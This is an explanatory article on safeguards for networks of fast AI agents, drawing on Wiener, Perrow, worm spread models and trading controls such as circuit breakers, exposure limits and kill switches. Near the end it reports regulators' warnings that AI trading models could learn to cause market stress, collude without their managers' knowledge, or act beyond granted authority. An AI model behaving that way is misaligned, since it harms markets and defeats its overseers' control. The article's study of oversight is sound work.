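# Safeguards for networks of AI agents that act faster than people can supervise

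## Why fast, connected agents are hard to supervise

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. Agents whose actions affect one another form an agent network, even if nobody designed them as one. Safeguards for such networks are limits, checks and controls meant to keep one agent's mistake from spreading to the rest. Much of the thinking behind them comes from older fields, such as control engineering, computer security and the study of industrial accidents. People in those fields had already faced the basic problem that a process can finish doing its damage before the people in charge understand that anything is wrong.

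### How agents work and how they affect one another

Most of the new agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides such an agent into three parts. The model does the planning, meaning that it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, whether or not the model understands it. The harness, a layer of software around the model, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. In the harness, an operator can also install an approval checkpoint, where the agent waits for a person to agree.

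Unlike a chatbot's answer, which stays on the screen until somebody uses it, an agent's first output takes effect before anyone reads it if the agent has no checkpoints. The agent's second step then builds on the first.

Agents affect one another directly when one sends a message, such as a task, a result or a false statement, that another takes as input. They can also affect one another indirectly, without exchanging messages, when they edit the same file, compete for the same machine's processor, or trade in the same market. Message logs don't record this indirect influence, so some designs keep a provenance record, which lists the agents that produced and used each piece of data. Both kinds of influence can spread a cascade, a chain in which one agent's error or action triggers others.

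### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

The argument that speed undermines supervision goes back at least to Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Computers were spreading quickly through American factories at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in US manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

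Wiener argued that machines already act faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so human criticism of what a machine does may arrive after the task is over. Machines that learn make this worse because their designers lose sight of how they reach their results. His example was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Human control depends on feedback, so even with a working off switch, a person needs information to know when to use it. Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they receive no signals about where their limbs are.

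Wiener therefore concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", the people who start it should be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. One of the article's examples is a slow process, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The danger therefore depends more on the machine's pace relative to the owner's information than on its absolute speed. Wiener's conclusion weakens if engineers can slow the machine enough for people to intervene or make its actions reversible.

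Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a celebrated checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. In comments on Wiener's work written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also credited computers with being a million times faster than the brain.

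Samuel has a point about blame, and it usefully corrects talk of machines with designs of their own, but it doesn't answer the argument about time. The bottle factory has no will either, yet it ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner specified. Samuel's account of where a machine's apparent intentions come from is also outdated, because nobody wrote down the rules from which the subsidiary goals of agents based on language models follow. In an essay on interacting agents, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that earlier autonomous systems followed a known set of rules, whereas these agents run on computations that are hard to observe and can give different outputs for the same input.

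### Three difficulties that need different remedies

Wiener wrote about a single machine with a badly stated purpose. This is an intent mismatch, a gap between what the designers wanted and what an agent, or a group of agents, pursues. In his grimmest example, a machine trained on war games to fight a nuclear war might win on points at the cost of national survival. In principle, careful testing of the single machine could reveal such a gap.

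A correct action can also cause harm. Suppose an operator tells an agent to delete all files on a shared disk that nobody has opened for 90 days, and it does. Another agent, which opens one of those files once a year to compute a tax payment, finds it missing and uses an old estimate instead. Neither agent pursued a wrong goal, but neither agent's instructions mentioned that the tax computation depended on a file the first agent might delete. A reviewer who inspected only the deletion would have approved it.

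Some behaviour appears only when agents interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact once in use. Errors that are acceptable in one agent may compound in a network, and agents that faithfully serve different owners can come into conflict because the owners' interests differ. SIPRI gives the example of two states' cyber agents, one attacking and one defending. Each learns that more aggressive methods work better, and the exchange escalates beyond what either state wanted. The 2010 flash crash was a real case of damaging interaction between trading algorithms.

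Hammond and colleagues also list correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, data or surroundings. Copying software costs almost nothing, so one trained model can run as millions of instances that all start with the same weaknesses.

### Coupling and complexity

Sociologists of accidents reached a similar view by studying power stations and chemical plants. In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow traced the idea to a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that small local failures are inevitable in a complex organisation, and that two properties determine whether they stay small.

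RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note with an aviation example, uses "interactive complexity" to mean how complicated the interfaces between a system's parts are. When they are very complicated, interactions between the parts can cause an accident without any one part being to blame. Tight coupling concerns time and slack. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, describes processes that must finish within a certain period once they start, so nobody can pause them to think.

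A system can have either property without the other. Perrow's example of complexity without tight coupling is a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or retract a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled, so nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings down others. Nuclear power has both properties, and Perrow advised that systems of that sort with catastrophic potential should perhaps not exist.

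An agent network can easily be both complex and tightly coupled. When many agents can write to the same files, they interact in ways that no one has listed, and when they use one another's output as soon as it appears, there is no slack. Not everyone accepts that catastrophe is intrinsic to such systems, and software gives some reason for doubt because its designers can choose how tightly to couple the parts. They can restore some slack with a queue, a delay or a saved copy of yesterday's data.

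### A model of response delay

How much slack is enough? A simple model gives a first answer. Suppose the number of agents affected by a fault doubles every *T* seconds. Let *D* be the response delay: the time from the start of the fault to the moment a countermeasure takes effect, including detection, decision and execution. By then the fault has multiplied by

2^(*D*/*T*).

If the doubling time *T* is 10 seconds and a person needs five minutes to notice, decide and act, there is time for 30 doublings. That is growth by a factor of about a billion, so in practice the only limit is the size of the network. An automatic response after two seconds allows growth of about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2).

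Because the delay is in the exponent, cutting the human response time from five minutes to two and a half reduces the growth factor from a billion to its square root, about 33,000. Doubling *T* has the same effect. To keep growth below a factor of *k*, the response has to arrive within *T* × log₂ *k* seconds, which is 66 seconds for *k* = 100 and *T* = 10.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 provides a real-world check on the model. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, and this one exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that already had a fix. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Growing from one machine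 to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, or about two minutes and 20 seconds at that rate. The worm reached its full scanning rate after roughly three minutes, so the model fits the early phase well.

Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour. The filters relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Filtering within an hour could have limited the spread of Code Red, a 2001 worm whose population doubled about every 37 minutes. The table shows the formula's results for both worms, the ten-second example, and the same example slowed tenfold.

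| Doubling time | Growth in 2 seconds | Growth in 5 minutes | Growth in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | ×1.18 | ×42 billion | beyond any network |
| 10 seconds | ×1.15 | ×1.1 billion | beyond any network |
| 100 seconds | ×1.01 | ×8 | ×69 billion |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | ×1.00 | ×1.10 | ×3.1 |

The larger entries are impossible, of course, and that is the model's plainest failure. Carried on for ten minutes, Slammer's doubling would give about 10²¹ machines. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a simulation study of the same year, use the standard correction from epidemiology. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable population and β the rate of contact, then

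d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*).

While *i* is small, it doubles every *T* = ln 2/β. As *i* grows, more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected, so growth slows and the curve flattens into an S. At Slammer's initial rate, *i* would rise from 1% to 50% in about 56 seconds, which is roughly the time between a minor incident and a widespread one. Slammer eventually spread more slowly than even the S-curve predicts, because its copies competed for bandwidth.

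Chance also affects how far a worm spreads, since a few lucky hits early on are enough to make one outbreak much larger than another. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, an average of 55% of machines were infected after four hours, but designers who want to be safe in 95 cases out of 100 must plan for 80%.

Agents differ from the model in other ways too. A worm makes identical copies of itself, whereas an agent's error may change as it spreads, or stop spreading because the next agent ignores it. Agents built on language models can take seconds or minutes over a single step, so the ten-second figure is illustrative, not measured. A correlated failure also hardly needs to spread. If a thousand agents fail together, even a response within two seconds has a thousand failed agents to deal with from the start.

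### What the model implies for safeguards

The damage from a fault depends on how many agents have it at the start, how fast it spreads, how long the response takes, how many agents it can reach, how much harm each can do, and how much of that harm can be reversed. Each kind of safeguard addresses one or more of these factors.

Restricting an agent's authority means giving it fewer permissions. An agent that can read a database but not delete from it can do less harm when it fails. A sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, applies the same idea to everything outside the task. Even when the response to a fault is slow, these limits shrink the blast radius, meaning everything the fault can damage before it is contained. They also reduce the useful work the agent can do.

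Operators can slow agents down with a rate limit, a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a given time. If the limit stretches a problem's doubling time from 10 to 100 seconds, the problem grows eightfold during a five-minute delay instead of about a billionfold. But the limit only slows the growth, so someone still has to intervene. *Internet Quarantine* discusses a scheme in which every computer limits its connections to new machines. Universal use could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but the growth would still be exponential.

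Separating agents, so that they do not share files, machines or credentials, limits how many a fault can reach. Running different models in different parts of a network reduces correlated failure. If separation is only partial, a fault can still spread widely. In one simulation by Moore and colleagues, the 100 best-connected internet providers blocked a worm on 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18% of those machines within a day through the remaining paths, even when the blocking began in under a second.

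A pre-action check automatically tests each action before the agent carries it out. Such checks can stop a fault at its source or break a cascade already under way. The cascade shrinks if the checks catch enough bad actions that each faulty agent sets off fewer than one other on average. But a check that tests one action at a time will pass the 90-day file deletion described earlier, since nothing in the action itself is wrong.

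Halting is the safeguard that shortens *D*. A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops an agent or a whole system at once, by hand or automatically. How well a halt works depends heavily on what it targets. In the simulations of Code Red, blocking infected machines one by one worked only if each block came within 20 minutes, while blocking the worm's characteristic content could take up to two hours because one notice covered every copy. The equivalent for agents would be to suspend a type of action everywhere instead of stopping agents one by one, though this works only if the faulty actions have something recognisable in common.

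The last kind of safeguard is undoing the action, such as by restoring files from a backup, reversing a payment, or rolling back a change in a program. An action that can be undone no longer meets Wiener's condition of being irrevocable, and undoing works after every other measure has failed. However, it requires a record of what happened, and some actions, such as disclosing a secret, can't be undone by any engineering. It can also be slow. After the Code Red worm, most machines took 16 days to get the patch for the hole it had used.

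### People in the loop and on the loop

When a human is in the loop, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. A human on the loop instead watches the agent act by itself and can step in.

Requiring a person to approve every action may well be the safest choice for a single agent with a few weighty decisions, but it becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. If 200 agents each act once every ten seconds, they take 72,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action gets through 120 an hour, so the network needs 600 reviewers working at all times. With only ten, the agents run at a sixtieth of their speed, which removes most of the reason for using them. Overloaded reviewers will also be tempted to approve actions without reading them. Even a careful reviewer sees one action at a time, and so misses harm that comes from combinations of actions. Reid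 and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures such systems are prone to.

A human on the loop avoids the queue but brings back the full response delay. The person has to notice the fault, understand it and act, and with a ten-second doubling time, a delay of even one minute allows 64-fold growth. SIPRI describes monitoring systems at AI laboratories whose circuit breakers call for human intervention once activity crosses a threshold. A breaker that only raises an alarm leaves the human delay in place. If it pauses the agents before calling someone, only the machine's delay matters, and the person can take an hour to decide whether to restart them.

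An automatic pause moves human judgement to before the fault, when someone chooses the threshold, and to after the pause. It also adds another fast machine to the system, and someone has to state its purpose in advance. The Slammer worm happened to use a network port that few critical services needed, so blocking that port caused little disruption. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) note in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that if the worm had used the port that carries ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

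## Automated trading: halts and order limits

Securities markets have more experience with fast automated actors than any other network. In algorithmic trading, a program decides what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and can send an order to an exchange in less than a thousandth of a second. Thousands of these programs affect one another because their orders move prices. Most follow fixed rules or statistical formulas to do one narrow job, with no language model planning the next step, so they are not AI agents in today's sense. But they act faster than their owners can follow, and after several expensive accidents regulators have put safeguards at every level, from the single order to the whole market.

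### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors already worried about events in Europe, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fullest reconstruction is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Its final findings came out that September.

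At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company used a program that sold at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using methods that considered price and time.

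The rule depended on high volume meaning many willing buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a position only briefly and try to end up with none. They soon sold the contracts on, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This "hot potato" trading, as the staff called it, raised the volume without bringing in any lasting buyer, and the fund's program was set to sell faster as volume rose.

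A simplified calculation shows when such a rule runs away. Suppose other traders account for *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *r* further trades as the fast firms pass it along. If *V*ₙ is the volume in minute *n*, then

*V*ₙ₊₁ = *B* + 0.09(1 + *r*)*V*ₙ.

With *r* = 5, volume settles at a little over twice *B*. If *r* is above about 10.1, the multiplier exceeds 1, and both volume and selling grow every minute until something else stops them. A reviewer who tested the fund's program alone would have had no reason to think about *r*, because it depends on what other firms' programs do.

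In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27, the E-mini fell more than 5%. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The last drop was too fast for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a combined 1,100 contracts.

That drop set off an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. When a chain of these orders would carry the price outside a set range, the exchange's computers suspend trading before those orders execute. They suspended it for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

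The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It then kept following the same rule and sold the other 40,000 while the market recovered. This is good evidence that the pause broke the loop, though the price may have fallen far enough by then to attract buyers even without the pause.

The pause covered only futures, and the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally. This was prudent for each firm, but together they removed the buyers, and some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a cent. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, an SEC staff paper by Moise and Flaherty (2017), reports that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled them after the close. The market-wide circuit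 breaker was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell 9.2%, short of the 10% threshold, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020).

The staff's emphasis on one large order is open to dispute. CME Group (2010) responded that the sales were genuine hedging and that its own controls had worked as designed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini on that day and others by using a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

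### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash did not require any program to malfunction, but two years later a program malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight's software acted in ways the firm did not intend. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

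Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested Power Peg again.

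In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. The function no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more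 than $460 million. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

Knight's first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

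Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. Dividing the final positions by 45 minutes gives an average growth of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control. Its monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't show the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when volume was high. When the market opened, senior staff saw the account growing but couldn't tell where the shares were coming from.

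Staff then tried to repair the fault by removing the newest code, which they suspected was the cause, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, which began sending orders from them as well. Undoing a change is normally a safeguard, but here it spread the fault because staff had guessed wrong about the cause. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that. They spent the response delay on diagnosis while the router kept trading.

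### Limits inside the firm

Knight was already subject to a rule against this sort of accident. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, and it requires automatic tests before an order leaves the firm:

- The system adds up the financial exposure of each customer and of the whole firm, and blocks orders that would take the total over a limit set in advance.
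- It blocks orders whose price or size is out of range, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- It checks that the order complies with trading regulations.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

These are pre-action checks, but because they keep a running total, they can catch problems that a check on one action at a time would miss. Each child order from Knight's router looked ordinary, and only the total was abnormal. The position of a check also matters. Knight tested orders on their way into the router but had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges, where comparing orders in with orders out would have exposed the fault.

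The rule alone did not prevent the failure at Knight. The firm's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not apply the lesson more broadly. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

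A firm that complies fully can still contribute to a crash. A limit on exposure protects the broker and its customers from their own mistakes. The fund that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 was hedging shares it owned, and it sold in small orders that would probably all have been within such a limit.

European rules also require a kill function. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all exchanges. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one program without stopping the rest. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

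Someone must still decide to use the kill switch, and cancelling waiting orders does not undo completed trades. Knight's router was completing almost 1,500 trades a second, so cancelling orders would have achieved little unless staff also stopped the router from sending more. Automatic limits have to contain the damage until a person activates the kill switch.

### Price bands for a single stock

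The next safeguard belongs to the exchanges. A month after the flash crash they began halting individual stocks that moved too sharply, and in April 2013 they started replacing those halts with a subtler system called Limit Up-Limit Down. It works in steps:

1. A central data processor averages each stock's trade prices over the past five minutes. This average becomes the reference price, which changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%.
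2. The processor sets a band around the reference price. For most of the day it is 5% either way for large companies' shares above $3, and 10% for most others. No trade may take place outside the band.
3. Suppose the reference price is $100 and the band's lower edge is $95. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $95 while the best bid is lower still, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
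4. If traders buy or withdraw all the shares on offer at $95 within that time, trading carries on. If not, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that binds every other exchange.
5. Trading restarts with an auction, which sets a new price from all the orders collected.

The 15-second wait is meant to distinguish a momentary shortage of buyers from a real change in a stock's value, and it seems to do so reasonably well. Moise and Flaherty found that most limit states ended within the 15 seconds. Among larger stocks, pauses occurred on only 18% of days, though among smaller stocks they occurred every day. Prices tended to return to the old band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses were triggered by a temporary shortage of buyers rather than a lasting fall in value.

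The system was also meant to reduce clearly erroneous trades. Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a stand-in for these and found no overall reduction compared with the simpler halts of 2010 to 2013.

The system's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when a worldwide sell-off reached New York as the market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Those 327 products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

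One safeguard appears to have set off another. Traders price a fund by looking at the shares inside it, and separate protections against a sell-off had kept nearly half of those shares from trading at the New York open. Without those share prices, the funds' own prices fell sharply and hit their bands. This can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

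Restarting trading was also hard. A fund specialist in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* complained that a five-minute halt was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so thinly traded funds reopened and then halted again. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which he believed led to repeated halts.

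The exchanges found one fault in how the system set its price bands. According to their analysis, cited by the SEC, most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction. For these securities, the system had centred the bands on the midpoint between the first bid and offer, which could be far from any realistic price. Since July 2016 it has used the previous day's close instead. Repeated halts were annoying, but they were still better than what happened in 2010, when nothing stopped shares from trading at a cent.

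*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested a price band and a full trading halt in a simulated market where erroneous sell orders push the price down. The two prevented falls about equally well when they used the same price range and time window. The simulation covered only mistaken orders, and a fall with a real cause might turn out differently, according to the paper.

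### Halting the whole market

The exchanges halt all trading together when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither halt can happen twice in a day or start after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The exchanges had halted trading market-wide only once, in 1997, before the pandemic set off four halts within ten days. The times below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

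| Date in March 2020 | Time the fall reached 7% | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The automated part of the system worked well. Computers recalculated the index every second, and when it crossed the threshold they sent messages that halted more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. But index futures were halted about a minute late because CME did not receive the stock exchanges' data feed. Its staff had to listen for the announcement on a conference call and halt trading by hand. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

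Whether the halts helped is harder to establish. The working group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm. It noted that prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But the group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, and it mostly compared the market before and after the halts. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, when trading is often most erratic, so some of the calm might have come without them.

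*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Immediately after trading reopened, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose. Trading volume also rose, and traders bought more of the worst-hit stocks. The study concludes that, on balance, the halts helped.

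On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't by itself mean the halts failed, since the pandemic was real news and a halt is supposed to give people time to absorb news, not to reverse it. But it does raise the question of whether the market needed to be stopped. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold that month, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

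### The magnet effect

Traders have long suspected that prices fall faster as they near a known threshold for a halt, because people hurry to sell before the market shuts. This seems to have happened in China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day, 4 January, the market hit both thresholds, with only seven minutes of trading between the reopening and the closure. Three days later the whole session lasted half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

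Something similar happened in the US in 1997, when the thresholds for a halt were narrower than today's. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 prices had fallen to the next threshold. Such episodes can't show whether halts deepen a decline, since bad news might have driven prices down just as far without one.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. The model is easiest to follow in the earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017). Two groups of investors disagree about a stock's future dividends. With the breaker, trading ends the first time the price falls by a fraction α from its opening level *S*₀, to (1 − α)*S*₀.

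Without a circuit breaker, the stock's price is an average of the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. Optimists borrow to buy extra shares, which is tolerable as long as they can sell quickly when the news turns bad. They can't sell during a halt, so it isn't safe to hold shares bought with borrowed money through one. At the threshold, the optimists therefore have to sell those shares, and the only buyers are the pessimists. The price then has to match the pessimists' valuation, however little money they have.

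Suppose the optimists value the stock at $100 and the pessimists at $90. If the optimists hold 90% of the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker is about $99, and the halt lowers it by about $9. If the two groups are equally rich, the price without a breaker is about $95, and the halt lowers it by about $5. The effect is therefore strongest when pessimists hold little of the wealth. Because the optimists expect the halt, they also start selling before the price reaches the threshold, which pushes the price closer to it.

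Price records from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often a given threshold will trip it, because the breaker's presence changes how people trade.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold, trading activity, volatility and the likelihood of sharp drops all increased, and volatility rose faster the closer the market got. This matches the model, but large falls also make markets volatile where there is no circuit breaker, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in volatility the threshold caused.

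Other data are mixed. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, a study of Chinese index futures, found that volatility stayed level as a halt approached but sudden price jumps became more likely. The WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, studied the US halts of March 2020 and presented its results as evidence that circuit breakers work, but it has an interest in that conclusion because its members operate circuit breakers.

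A better argument for halts than the disputed data is that the model assumes a market with no panic, errors or broken software. It can therefore measure the harm a halt does but not the harm it prevents, as noted in the 2017 draft. Even in the model, a breaker makes the largest daily swings rarer, though it makes medium-sized ones more common. The later abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), concludes that investors can end up better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mostly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

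Much of the disagreement is about which kind of price fall a halt should stop. If prices drop because of news, a halt blocks people who have good reasons to trade. If they drop because trading programs are caught in a loop, those people lose little from a short interruption. The five-second pause of 2010 interrupted a loop, and it was too brief and too sudden for anyone to fear being locked in. A 15-minute halt is long enough to give traders a reason to sell before it starts, and a published threshold gives them time to do so.

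According to Vereckey, Chen advises setting thresholds that are wide compared with a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* takes a step in that direction. In its model, volatility triggers the halt, and the magnet effect weakens.

### Removing the reward for speed

All these safeguards leave programs racing one another between halts. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, 2015) proposes ending this race, which it attributes to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

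Suppose news makes a share worth ten cents more than a market maker is asking for it. The market maker sends a message to cancel the outdated offer, while nine equally fast rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so nine times out of ten the market maker sells at the old price. It covers these losses by charging every investor a little more. Being slightly faster is worth a great deal, and firms pay for it. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

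In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them all as simultaneous. It then finds the single price at which supply meets demand. The market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it fails to, the nine rivals must outbid one another, which pushes the price up to the share's new value. A speed advantage of δ seconds matters only when the news arrives in the last δ seconds of the interval. If the interval lasts τ seconds, that happens a fraction δ/τ of the time. For an advantage of a tenth of a millisecond and an interval of a tenth of a second, that is one case in a thousand.

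The proposal is mainly meant to make trading cheaper, and a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for a person to intervene. It might not have prevented the flash crash, since the fast firms could have passed contracts around in ten auctions a second. But when speed earns nothing, a firm has less reason to leave out a check that takes a few milliseconds, and its programs can look at all the latest information before they act. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

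### AI agents and the limits of the comparison

Regulators have begun to consider the risks of trading programs that are AI agents. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, which would be a correlated failure. It added that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or that models could collude without their managers' knowledge. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning might be hard to audit. It created no new rules but suggested that firms consider human checkpoints, records of what agents do, and limits on their actions.

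Existing trading controls would still apply to an AI agent that places orders. An exposure limit blocks any order that would exceed it, whatever kind of program sent the order. But most networks of AI agents are not markets, and they often lack four features that make trading controls workable.

Markets have a price, a single, constantly updated number that is widely accepted as a measure of trouble, though an imperfect one. A group of agents editing shared files has no equivalent, so it isn't obvious what a circuit breaker should measure. This is a problem for proposals to use market-style halts for AI agents in general.

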